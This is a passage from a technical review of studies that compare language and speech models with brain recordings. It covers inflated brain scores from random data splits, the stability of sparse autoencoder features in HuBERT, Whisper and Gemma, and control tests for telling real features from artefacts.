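*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three small sets of brain recordings used in an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. That study reported that the language models best at predicting the next word were also best at predicting brain activity, but it split its data into training and test sets at random, moment by moment. To measure how much this inflated the scores, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no language and records only which moments lie close together within the same passage, sentence or story.

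With random splits, this baseline did about as well as the language model GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, its score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL still predicted some of the brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues then tested how much of that remaining prediction could come from two simple signals, the position of a word or sentence in the text and the number of words per measurement. For the passages, they also added word vectors that ignore context.

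| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's result explained by nearness in time, random splits | Share explained by the simple signals, clean splits |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | over 80% | over 85% |
| ECoG, 5 people reading sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With clean splits, the link between next-word prediction and brain score disappeared among models that use context. For the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with random splits, while the middle layers scored best with clean ones. Across its 48 layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the words of a sentence, so a bad split can largely reverse the ordering of layers. Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained,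 which is a reason to check whether similar signals are behind the high scores of untrained speech networks.

These results concern text models and three unusual sets of recordings. In a public review of the preprint, Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, called the criticism "unequivocally correct" about the errors but warned against extending it to the whole field. Nastase checked a number of other studies, found that they had kept neighbouring moments together when splitting their data, and pointed out that larger recordings of natural stories had reproduced the link with next-word prediction. Nastase worked on several of these studies, including Goldstein and colleagues' study of everyday conversations, and describes the selection as biased. But Hadidi and colleagues reached a similar count in the published version, where only one of 28 studies that used other recordings had split the data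 at random.

Position in the recording is harder to dismiss, because few studies control for it. Hadidi and colleagues cite earlier work that found position signals in the first 100 seconds of stories. The sliding window that Shimizu and colleagues used gives some protection against this problem. After the first half-minute, the vector they keep always has the same position in the input, so the network gets no direct information about how much of the podcast has played.

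Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher bar. Jia compared six small text models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, with three main sets of brain recordings, including the podcast that Shimizu and colleagues used. To pass, a model had to do four things:

- predict the brain better than simple baselines and better than the best of several controls;
- reproduce the way one brain site relates to the others;
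- lose accuracy on the matching brain responses when Jia removed a particular kind of information, such as sentence structure;
- come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

The controls included random features of the same size, random features that change equally slowly, and the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests. Looser rules would have produced many successes. For example, 196 of 414 prediction results beat the simple baselines, but none of those also beat the best control.

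The tests behind this result may have been too hard for the data. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results had a positive correlation, whereas Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello predicted the same podcast recordings with language models of similar size. Models also had to beat the best of several noisy controls, and one of these will often score well by luck. When Jia used one person's brain in place of the model, the test of relations between sites succeeded in all nine versions for one set of recordings but in none for the podcast. If even another person's brain fails on the podcast, a language model's failure there is weak evidence. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can absorb real language-related signals and limits the conclusion to the models and data tested.

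Other work on text models suggests that a comparison with the brain can reflect something real even when the overall result is poor. The cross-lingual study found that FastText, which gives every word a fixed vector, predicted fMRI responses in three languages at least as well as multilingual BERT did. Yet in 46 small cortical areas, BERT's twelfth layer explained variance that its input layer did not, and no area showed the reverse. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, compared language models that match the brain poorly with otherwise similar ones that match it well, and found that the poorly matched models were substantially worse at language tasks. The brain score is therefore connected to something the models need for those tasks. This could still be ordinary information about words, so the result doesn't rule out simple properties as the explanation.

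### Matching one area or the pattern across areas

A network that predicts one brain area well might predict most other areas just as well. Höfling and colleagues therefore tested whether networks match the relations between areas. They studied vision, so their results don't apply directly to speech.

For each visual area, they measured how well one person's responses there matched another person's responses in every area. This list of scores is the area's alignment pattern. They made the same kind of list for the best layer of each network and correlated the two lists.

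In an invented example, the primary visual cortex of one person matches three areas of another person's brain, from early to late, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. One network has scores of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.1 with those areas, and a second has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. On the first area alone, the networks tie. Across all three, the first network's scores have a correlation of almost 1 with the human scores, and the second network's have a correlation of −0.57. But correlation ignores the overall size of the differences between areas, so a third network with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 would reach 0.90 although it barely distinguishes them.

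The human patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between areas. For six areas, they also resembled the anatomical connections between areas more than chance would predict. No network's patterns resembled the human ones as closely as people's patterns resembled each other. The V-JEPA networks had the highest ordinary scores, but their patterns were often unlike the human ones. Requiring a good pattern as well as a good score ruled out the V-JEPA networks for most areas and left far fewer candidates.

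This matters for speech because HuBERT's layers all predicted Heschl's gyrus about equally well, so a high score there cannot identify a layer. The pattern of scores across Heschl's gyrus, the superior temporal gyrus and the frontal areas might identify one. Testing this would require recordings of the same areas in many people, which fMRI can provide more easily than electrode grids placed for medical reasons.

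### What survives

The basic finding that speech networks predict brain responses holds up. Shimizu and colleagues tested on long unbroken stretches of speech, so similarity between neighbouring moments cannot explain their scores, and random features do much worse than trained layers. The broad trend across layers from acoustic detail to phonemes, and then to grammar and meaning, also holds up, but classifiers trained on activation vectors had already found it without any brain data. The brain recordings show that the cortex responds to the same kinds of information, though the evidence is much stronger for phonemes than for meaning.

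For dictionary features, the most informative part of the match is the part that known properties don't explain. That part is at most about a quarter of what the latest layers explain. A feature that still improves the prediction after all six sets of known properties are included would be more interesting than one that a list of phonemes can replace. But ridge regression gives almost the same score when the directions are rotated, so a researcher would still have to show that the feature's direction does better than others from the same layer.

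## Dictionary features tested against brain recordings

For speech networks, most of the evidence about individual features comes from Aparin and colleagues, who measured how far their dictionaries for HuBERT and Whisper agreed with one another and compared some of the features with EEG. The agreement between dictionaries matters for interpreting the EEG result, because a brain recording can hardly confirm a feature that disappears when someone retrains the SAE.

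### Two networks, two dictionaries

A direction in HuBERT's activation space has no counterpart in Whisper's, so Aparin and colleagues compared features by when they were active. They ran 500 clips of read speech through the networks and counted two features as a match if both were active at more than half of the moments when at least one was. For example, two features that are each active at 100 moments must share at least 67 of them to match (67/133 ≈ 0.504). The table shows how many of the 6,144 HuBERT features had a match.

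| HuBERT layer | In a second SAE with a new random start | In Whisper's SAE for the same layer | In HuBERT's SAE for the next layer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 50 (0.8%) | 92 (1.5%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 (1.5%) | 258 (4%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 (1.1%) | 453 (7%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 (2.0%) | 1,466 (24%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 (2.9%) | – |

Aparin and colleagues write that over half of the features are consistent across random starts. For HuBERT this is true at layers 10 and 12, but at layer 1 a second SAE trained from a different random start reproduced only 7% of the features. Slow training may explain part of the inconsistency, because when they compared the finished SAE with the same SAE halfway through training, only 25% of the features matched at layer 1, compared with 82% at layer 10. The inconsistency at layer 1 is a problem for a depth hierarchy, because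 the early layers' acoustic features are supposed to be its foundation, yet they depend most on the random start.

Few features carry over from one tested layer to the next (last column), but this is better evidence for a depth hierarchy between layers 10 and 12 than between layers 1 and 4. At layer 10, 4,295 features recur when the SAE is retrained from a new start, but only 1,466 carry over to layer 12, so HuBERT probably does change what it represents between the two. Between layers 1 and 4, the turnover could come entirely from the SAEs, since only 419 features recur with a new start even at the same layer.

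The overlap with Whisper is below 3% at every layer tested, which Aparin and colleagues attribute to differences in the two networks' training. Yet both dictionaries contain a lot of information about phonemes. The researchers gave a feature a phoneme label if more than half of the moments when it was active fell on that phoneme. When they tested these labels on new speech at layer 12, at least one active feature had the right label 89% of the time for HuBERT and 92% for Whisper. The test is easy to pass because about 50 features are active at once and only one needs the right label, but the results suggest that the two SAEs divide up similar information in different ways.

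Studies of whole layers suggest that both networks roughly match the cortex layer by layer. If they do, the match can't depend on a common set of dictionary features, because the two dictionaries share hardly any. The cortex and the two networks may share phonetic information that each SAE divides differently. Or the cortex may contain both HuBERT's features and Whisper's, since nothing limits it to 6,144 features. Either way, a good layer score supports both dictionaries equally, even though about 97% of the entries in one have no match in the other. Both dictionaries could therefore inherit their layers' scores without having the right units, as the readout derivation predicted.

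The true overlap is probably higher than 3%, because the matching rule misses some features that are essentially the same. If Whisper's SAE splits a HuBERT feature into two halves, each half overlaps with the original by exactly 0.5 and fails to match. A difference in timing can also prevent a match. A feature that is active for four vectors in HuBERT and starts two vectors later in Whisper has an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The result also depends on the test audio. At layer 12, 180 features matched on speech, but only 13 matched on sound effects and 6 on music, so the features the two networks share at that depth seem to be mostly about speech. Aparin and colleagues chose features for the EEG test at random, although those 180 would have been the obvious ones to compare with a brain.

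Single features also cover less of a vowel than their labels suggest. In recordings of people pronouncing letters of the alphabet, one or two features were enough to recognise a given vowel. But erasing the letter A from HuBERT's features required removing about 1,150 of them, or 19% of the dictionary. With a more constrained classifier, removing 160 to 400 was enough to erase a vowel. Even with the lower numbers, a match between one /a/ feature and one electrode involves only a small part of what the network represents about /a/.

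### One electrode and one layer

The EEG recordings came from an earlier study by Broderick and colleagues, in which 19 people listened to an audiobook, 15 minutes each. Broderick and colleagues wanted to know how the brain responds to words with unexpected meanings, and an electrode called Pz, on the midline towards the back of the head, had been among the most informative. Aparin and colleagues used only that electrode. They took features from layer 12 of each network. (They name Whisper-base in their description of the test, but that version has six encoder layers, so they presumably mean Whisper-small.)

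They drew 1,000 features at random from each network, choosing only among those that were active at least once per second on average. This rule favours common features, because with 50 vectors per second and 50 active features per vector, an average feature in a dictionary of 6,144 is active only about 0.4 times per second. For each feature they fitted a temporal response function, with one weight per delay. They used six minutes of the recordings to find the delays at which the weight was lowest and highest, and the other nine minutes to test whether the weights at those two delays were significantly below and above zero, respectively. After correction for the number of tests, about 10 of the Whisper features (1%) and 15 of the HuBERT features (1.5%) had a significant weight.

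Choosing the delays on one part of the recording and testing them on another was a sound precaution. The correction is also strict. It is designed to keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, whereas 2,000 uncorrected tests per network would produce about 100 false positives. The 25 or so features that passed therefore probably follow something in the EEG. The failure of the other 98% or 99% is only weak evidence that they don't, given such a strict threshold and a single noisy electrode.

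It is much less clear what the successful features follow. The researchers kept EEG frequencies between 1 and 8 cycles per second, a range in which the signal tends to follow the rise and fall of loudness in speech. Vowels are the loudest speech sounds, and many of the successful features are active mostly on particular vowels. Loudness alone might therefore produce the match. Several comparisons that Aparin and colleagues do not report would help to settle this:

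- the same regression with loudness, or a full spectrogram, competing with the feature;
- a plain list of the phonemes in the audiobook;
- the 768 artificial neurons of the same layer, tested one at a time;
- random directions in the same layer, with equally sparse activity;
- features from an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the network.

If 1.5% of random directions also passed, the result would be no evidence for the dictionary. If none passed, it would be fairly good evidence that the SAE had found directions especially related to the brain response, although loudness could still explain the relation. Aparin and colleagues list the single electrode and the linear model among their limitations, but conclude that some features are "well-aligned with brain activity", which is a stronger claim than a non-zero weight at one electrode supports.

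The experiment doesn't test any hierarchy. All the features came from layer 12, so there were no other layers to compare. One scalp electrode cannot show how brain areas are ordered, and an ordinary SAE does not rank its features from general to specific.

Changing the network's activity gave stronger evidence that the features matter. Whisper sometimes transcribes speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 features that best predicted these errors and shifted their activity away from the values associated with errors. This reduced the share of recordings without speech that Whisper mistook for speech from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as large raised that word error rate to 98%. The result supports, without brain recordings, the claim that Whisper uses these 100 features as a group.

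Better recordings for a comparison with speech features already exist. Ciferri and colleagues used the public podcast ECoG data to label electrodes by the class of speech sound they respond to most, such as front vowels or consonants made with both lips. They found that electrodes with the same label tend to cluster, though part of this clustering comes from the method, which used neighbouring electrodes to help determine each label. Researchers could compare a map like this with the phoneme features in a dictionary.

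### Eighteen features for a voxel

Most studies comparing dictionary features with fMRI have used text-based language models and scans of people listening to or reading the same words. These studies provide no direct evidence about HuBERT or Whisper, but researchers could apply the same methods to speech networks and would face many of the same problems.

Lepori and colleagues used high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-2B, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of a sentence. They then used sparse regression to choose the features that best predicted each voxel's activity, and ridge regression to refit their weights. Every regression model also included the sentence's surprisal, a measure of how improbable its words are under the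 language model.

To check the method, they began with four groups of voxels whose behaviour they already partly understood. The regression chose 18 features per voxel on average, and these predicted the responses about as well as the original activation vectors did. Equal prediction is not evidence for a dictionary. A small number of features might be, because sparse regression depends on the axes, but the regression chose about as many artificial neurons when it received Gemma's activation vectors directly, so by this measure the dictionary features are no closer to the voxels than the neurons are. The Matryoshka SAE did better than a standard SAE, which usually needed more features and predicted the responses less well.

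The regression often chose the same features in different people. One group contained 160 voxels, 20 per person, that respond more to abstract sentences than to concrete ones. The regression chose a feature for places and scenes, with a negative weight, in 156 of them, and a feature for emotions and relationships, with a positive weight, in 144. This consistency is less surprising because Lepori and colleagues had selected these voxels for following the same response pattern over the same 200 sentences. A regression will choose similar features for voxels with similar responses, whichever dictionary it uses.

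They chose the voxels of the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, independently of that pattern. Features chosen for one voxel predicted other voxels in the same person with an average score of 0.61, and voxels in other people with a score of 0.49. The score was almost the same whether the two voxels lay in the same language area (0.51) or in different ones (0.50), which gives little support for placing individual features in a cortical hierarchy. However, the dictionary clearly improved predictions in the temporal areas, while in the middle frontal gyrus surprisal alone did about as well as surprisal plus the dictionary. Lepori and colleagues found the same contrast in recordings of people reading sentences and of people listening to stories.

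The choice of features for any single voxel is less reliable. When the researchers split the sentences into two halves, 11 of the 15 most frequently chosen features were the same in both. But of all the features chosen for an individual voxel in either half, on average only 24% were chosen in both for abstract voxels, and 19% for concrete ones. This is far more overlap than chance would produce in a dictionary of 32,000 entries, but a different set of sentences could easily change which features are matched to a given voxel.

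Feature 44, one of the two most widely chosen features in the language network, is active on the first token of a sentence, whatever that token is. Because the researchers averaged over tokens, its value depends on how many tokens the sentence has. If its activity on the first token is 12, the average is 1.5 for a sentence of 8 tokens and 1.0 for one of 12. All the sentences had the same number of words, but Gemma splits rare words into several tokens, so a low value indicates a sentence with rare words, which people find harder to process. Feature 71, which was also chosen frequently, works the same way. Lepori and colleagues noticed this and labelled both as token-count features.

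### Do general features predict the brain best?

The first 128 features of the Matryoshka dictionary, its most general ones, make up 0.4% of the total, yet they predicted activity in the language network better than the other 30,000 or more features combined. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the match with the brain depends on a model's general features and very little on its fine-grained ones. This result is the most directly relevant to a granularity hierarchy of all those on dictionaries and brains.

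Each of the five nested groups had between 37 and 51 features active in at least 50 sentences. This addresses the simplest objection, that specific features are hardly ever active in 200 sentences.

The comparison between the first 128 features and the rest is uneven, because the larger set gives the regression more misleading candidates. Each fit used 160 sentences for training and the other 40 for testing. Of the first 128 features, 122 were active in at least one of the 200 sentences, compared with 10,846 of the rest. Even if none of these features were related to a voxel, the best of the 122 would correlate with it at about 0.22 in the training data by chance, and the best of the 10,846 at about 0.32. These estimates treat the features as independent, which exaggerates the difference. A fairer test would compare the first 128 with 128 specific features that are active equally often. In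 the story-listening recordings, which contain nine stories of about five minutes each, the most general features again predicted best, which partly addresses the problem.

Lepori and colleagues raise another problem with their own result. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If some respond to joy, some to fear and others to anger, a general emotion feature will predict the voxel best even though no neuron in it is tuned to emotion in general. They reply that a coarse set of features could conceivably have failed to predict voxels. This is a fair answer to the charge that the result is trivial, but it doesn't establish that the brain's own features are general. Averaging each feature over a whole sentence probably also favors general features, because it dilutes a feature that is active on only one word.

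Speech researchers who use ECoG would not need to average a feature over a sentence. But an electrode, like a voxel, combines the activity of many cells, so a recording over cells that prefer /s/, /f/ and "sh" would match a general fricative feature better than a feature for any one of those sounds.

### Regions predicted in advance

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, fixed their predictions before looking at the results. They took five kinds of meaning from three earlier research programmes on meaning in the brain: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places. They predicted which of five brain regions each kind should engage most. Features for emotion, for example, should do best in the anterior temporal lobe and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. In all, they selected 10 of the 25 combinations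 of meaning and region.

They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4 sort the features into types from the 20 tokens that activated each one most. They used the features from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had listened to 27 stories.

The observed pattern had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted one. Because the predictions were only yes or no, the highest possible correlation was 0.85, which would have required all ten marked combinations to score above all fifteen others. The alternatives did much worse, with 0.38 for principal components of the same activation vectors, 0.31 for ratings of individual words, and 0.04 for random features. Of the comparisons between dictionaries and brains, this is the nearest to a hard test, because the predictions were made in advance and rival descriptions of the same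 activity mostly failed.

How much this result supports the dictionary depends on how accurate the labels are. Guo and colleagues report that human annotators disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of features, although their breakdown by type implies about 21%. Errors on that scale don't undermine the result, because the rank correlation fell only to 0.58 when they changed 20% of the labels at random. A second language model, Claude 3 Opus, also mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels.

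Labelled features may predict the right regions simply because they mark the right words. GPT-4 puts a feature in the emotion group because it is active on words such as "terrified" and "furious". The group then indicates when emotional words occur in the story, which GPT-4 could have marked directly. It will therefore predict a region that responds to emotional words whether or not GPT-2 XL uses any of the features as units. Guo and colleagues compared their features with a method in which a language model answers questions about the text, and it predicted brain responses about as well overall (0.278 against 0.285). But they tested the map of regions only against principal components, word ratings and random features. The word ratings covered concreteness, emotion and social content but not places or events, so they could hardly have reproduced the whole map.

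The test also works on groups of features. About 6,700 features at layer 24 counted as semantic. If a different SAE split one emotion feature into five, the emotion group would still mark the same words. Increasing the dictionary size from about 8,000 to 32,000 entries changed the overall score for semantic features only from 0.268 to 0.287. This stability is reassuring for claims about brain regions, but it also means the recordings barely distinguish one dictionary size from another and are little help in choosing between them.

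Guo and colleagues meant each prediction to have the support of two of the three research programmes, but the prediction that links events to the inferior frontal cortex has the support of only one. They also write that seven combinations were significant and then name eight. The weakly supported prediction does not seem to produce the result. They count six of the seven significant combinations among the ten predicted ones, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.007. Without the weakly supported prediction, which was not one of the six, the probability falls to 0.003.

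Guo and colleagues also counted the types of feature at each layer of GPT-2 XL. Features tied to the form of words fell from 55% of the dictionary at the input to 5% at layer 44. Features for meaning peaked at 41% at layer 24, and features that track the model's uncertainty about the next word rose to 37% at layer 44. The features, or at least their labels, therefore form a hierarchy by depth, which the team found without brain data. Using the recordings, they also found that the layers richest in features for meaning are among those that predict the brain best. They tested brain regions at only one layer, so that test provides no evidence about the order of the layers.

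### Electrodes, crosscoders and a film

Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, examined ECoG recordings of people listening to a spoken story. Much the same individual dimensions of a language model's vectors seemed to matter in every region and at every moment. With SAE features and sparse regression, they found different subsets for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and different subsets before and after a word began. They attribute the earlier uniformity to each dimension mixing several features. In the fMRI result, by contrast, language areas largely shared their features. The difference may come from ECoG's better time resolution or from the choice of areas, since the superior temporal gyrus also processes sound. The finding favours the SAE's directions over the model's original ones. Whether it favours them over other sparse directions depends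 on how well a control dictionary would separate the same two regions.

A crosscoder puts the brain into the dictionary from the start. It has one list of activity levels f and two sets of directions, so that the same features rebuild both the model's activation vector x and the brain response y:

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

ŷ = f_1 g_1 + f_2 g_2 + …

Feature j helps rebuild only the model's activity if g_j is close to zero, and only the brain's if d_j is close to zero. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features between the Human Brain and Language Models* describes this approach for fMRI recordings of people listening to natural speech, labelling each feature by how much it helps predict the brain's activity and the model's. Language about the body, family and action tended to produce brain-specific features, and colloquial expressions tended to produce features specific to the language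 model. The method is useful for finding differences that an encoding score hides. But the brain recordings can't independently confirm a "shared" feature, because training already used them to choose it. The same objection applied to brain-tuned speech networks.

Zhang and colleagues studied three models that take in video, audio and text together, so the input is closer to that of speech networks. Their system, Brain-Scope, trains SAEs on these models and uses regressions to link the features to fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. For each pair of models, they took the features that best followed the brain responses and matched them one to one across the two models. The activity of matched features correlated at 0.51 to 0.53 on average, more than 13 times the highest value they got by shifting one model's activity in time.

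This result is compatible with the overlap of less than 3% between HuBERT and Whisper because the two measure different things. An average correlation of about 0.5 is a looser standard than requiring two features to share most of their active moments, and Zhang and colleagues matched only a selected set of just under 200 features per model. Those features all respond to the same film, and the researchers had chosen them because they follow the same brain signals. Shifting the activity in time rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show whether brain-aligned features recur across models more than other features do. We would need to know that before using the brain as a guide to which features are real.

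In a removal experiment, the researchers set between 98 and 115 brain-aligned features to zero in each model, then compared the effect with removing the same number of other features with similar activity. Removing the brain-aligned features lowered the correlation for brain predictions by an additional 0.010, 0.003 and 0.001 in the three models. Some extra damage was expected, because the researchers had chosen these features for their relation to the fMRI responses and did not refit the regression after removing them.

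The study's design did not guarantee an effect on the models' own performance. For one model, Qwen3-Omni, accuracy on a benchmark of multimodal questions fell from 61.3% to 51.7%, about 9 percentage points more than with the control features. Across five benchmarks, the extra loss was 1.7 points, or about 67 additional errors in 3,868 questions, and about 52 of those errors came from the first benchmark. The other two models lost almost nothing. So in one model, and mainly on one benchmark, features chosen for their agreement with the brain mattered more to performance than equally active ones. This is modest support for a link between brain agreement and the use claim, and none of the other studies described here tests that link.

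### Interpreting the brain or checking the features

Most of this work starts from the features and draws conclusions about the brain. The clearest case comes from a group of voxels that Lepori and colleagues could not explain with any earlier account. Ten features predicted a cluster of 32 of these voxels well. Most of the features concerned people, including relationships, pronouns and people taking part in events. The researchers then searched 1,490 similar voxels for the same profile. In the five participants with enough matching voxels, 80% of the matches lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds. Only 23% of the voxels that the ten features predicted well but with a different profile lay there. Because the search did not use location, this result is a good lead about the brain.

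This lead would be just as good if none of the ten features were a unit of Gemma, because any description of the sentences that separates people from scenery would have served. Lepori and colleagues write that they "merely require an unsupervised, interpretable feature basis", so the common criticism that SAE features lack causal relevance does not apply to them. That is right for their purpose, but it also means that nobody can use their result to answer the criticism.

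Using a voxel to validate a feature's label is circular if that label is the only evidence of what the voxel responds to. For example, someone reads the text that activates a feature and labels the feature "people". The feature predicts the voxel's activity, so the voxel apparently responds to people. Citing the voxel as evidence that the feature represents people then uses the label to confirm itself. To avoid this, researchers need to know from another source what the voxel responds to.

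Two of the studies have such a source for part of their work. Lepori and colleagues tested their method on voxels that had already been characterised using human ratings of the sentences, and Guo and colleagues took their map of regions from earlier research. Both studies could therefore use brain recordings to check the label claim, which is that features with certain labels behave as those labels would suggest. In the second study, this claim concerns whole groups of features. Testing the unit claim would also require comparing the SAE's directions with other directions that would carry the same label.

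Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used brain recordings to interpret models, in this case for vision. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* compares the activity of SAE units in image models with fMRI responses to the same photographs, voxel by voxel, and uses the resulting map to describe what each layer of a model does. Matching individual units to voxels could in principle provide evidence for one dictionary over another, but using the matches to describe layers does not test whether the features are the right ones.

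Using brain recordings to validate features also requires a stronger match than using features to interpret the recordings. Two descriptions that predict a voxel equally well are both useful for interpreting it, but validation needs a match that rival features probably wouldn't achieve. A study can therefore succeed completely as neuroscience and barely change the probability that its features are real.

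Feature 44, the token-count feature, shows how inferring a feature's meaning from its match with brain recordings can mislead. In Gemma it only marks the first token, but the regression selected it in all eight people. By the validation argument, it should therefore be one of the best-confirmed features in the dictionary, perhaps under the label "easy sentence".

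## Tests that could tell real features from artefacts

Feature 44 would have failed a simple test. A researcher could write pairs of sentences with equally familiar words that Gemma splits into different numbers of tokens. The feature's average activity would differ within each pair. The voxels would presumably respond alike to both sentences, which are equally easy, so their responses would no longer match the feature's activity.

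A real match and an accidental one can look the same on ordinary sentences, so a useful test needs conditions in which the two would give different results. The table lists six tests, with the expected results and main subject of each.

| Test | If the features are real | If they are artefacts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control dictionaries | They match the brain better than controls of the same size and sparsity | The controls do as well | Unit |
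| Retraining the SAE | The features return with a new random start and new settings | They disappear or change | Unit |
| New stimuli | The brain response follows the feature when its usual companions stay fixed | The response follows the companions | Label |
| Metamers | Sounds with the same feature activity produce the same brain response | The responses differ | Whether the brain shares the features |
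| Recovery profiles | They recover the same parts of the brain response as another person's brain does | They miss some of those parts | Whether the brain shares the information |
| Removal and steering | Changing them alters the network's output more than similar changes elsewhere | Other directions work as well | Use |

### Control dictionaries

A control dictionary is compared with the brain in the same way as the SAE's features but lacks one of their properties. Principal components keep most of a layer's variance but are not sparse. Random directions are not learned, but they can be as sparse as the SAE's features if the researcher sets their thresholds so that they are active equally often. Training an SAE on an untrained copy of the network removes only what the network learned, while the architecture, the sound and any biases of the SAE method stay the same.

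To check whether a scoring method depends on individual features, a researcher can multiply the SAE's 6,144 activity levels by a rotation matrix. This mixes every feature with the others, so the score should fall if it depends on individual features. Rotating the activation vectors before training the SAE would not work as a control, because the SAE could learn the same features again with rotated directions.

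Controls also need to match the features in size. Guo and colleagues built one random set with as many features as their semantic set and another with the same total variance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained-network control to text models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe what activates each feature, then tested whether the descriptions identified new examples. In the larger models, trained and random networks often scored similarly. Scores came close to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence.

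One possible reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure in the input. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with a sparse list z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse list but new directions. Speech also has sparse structure, so an SAE on an untrained HuBERT might well produce features for noise bursts or loud vowels. A feature that matched a phoneme would then be poor evidence that the network had learned anything.

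A different measure, the range of tokens on which a feature is active, did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models this range was wider at later layers, while in the random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The comparison is useful for testing a depth hierarchy because the random models show how much of the apparent order arises without learning.

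Heap and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In one-layer language models, interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random networks, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess network than in a random one. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs succeed on trained networks, not that SAEs fail on them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. One control froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. A softer version let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. On Gemma-2-2B, the softer control scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. Even the SAE with fully frozen directions matched the normal SAE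 at one sparsity setting, with an accuracy of 0.70, when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature.

In the softer control, the directions can still be substantially learned. A direction that has moved as far as the rule allows consists of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned one. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large. Explained variance was 0.85 for a normal SAE of one type, 0.79 for its softer control and 0.58 with fully frozen directions. Learning the directions therefore improves reconstruction, but the interpretability score is almost the same for fully learned and partly random directions.

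Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the type of SAE that Aparin and colleagues used for speech explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. An SAE that fixes the number of active features per vector rather than per batch recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, that SAE recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

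These conditions may be harsher than those in Whisper. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes about 100 neurons, which is all this artificial layer has. Whisper's layers have about three times as many neurons as the rule requires. But one SAE's near-perfect result shows that the task was possible, even though the others failed. Before comparing a speech dictionary with a brain, a researcher should run the same SAE on artificial data of similar size and sparsity.

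### Training the SAE again

Retraining an SAE to see which features recur requires no brain data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random initialisations. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B.

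With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur much more reliably than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly allowed for how rarely the unstable features are active.

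An unstable feature may still be meaningful. The unstable features in different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in artificial data, SAEs could recover the region spanned by a group of real features without recovering the features themselves. Something similar could happen with vowels if HuBERT represents them by their two lowest formants. The vowels would then lie roughly on a plane, which each SAE might divide differently. A researcher could compare the whole plane with the electrode recordings without making any claim about an /a/ feature.

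Stability does not guarantee that a feature is real either. The sparsity rule favours the merged direction (p + c)/√2 from the absorption example whatever the random start, so the same artefact could keep returning. Retraining should therefore also vary the dictionary size and the sparsity rule. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between starts in larger dictionaries, and more with an absolute-value penalty, the kind Cunningham and colleagues used, than with a fixed number of active features. Only 7% of HuBERT's features at layer 1 recurred, so requiring features to recur would remove most candidates there before any brain recordings were made.

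### Stimuli made for the test

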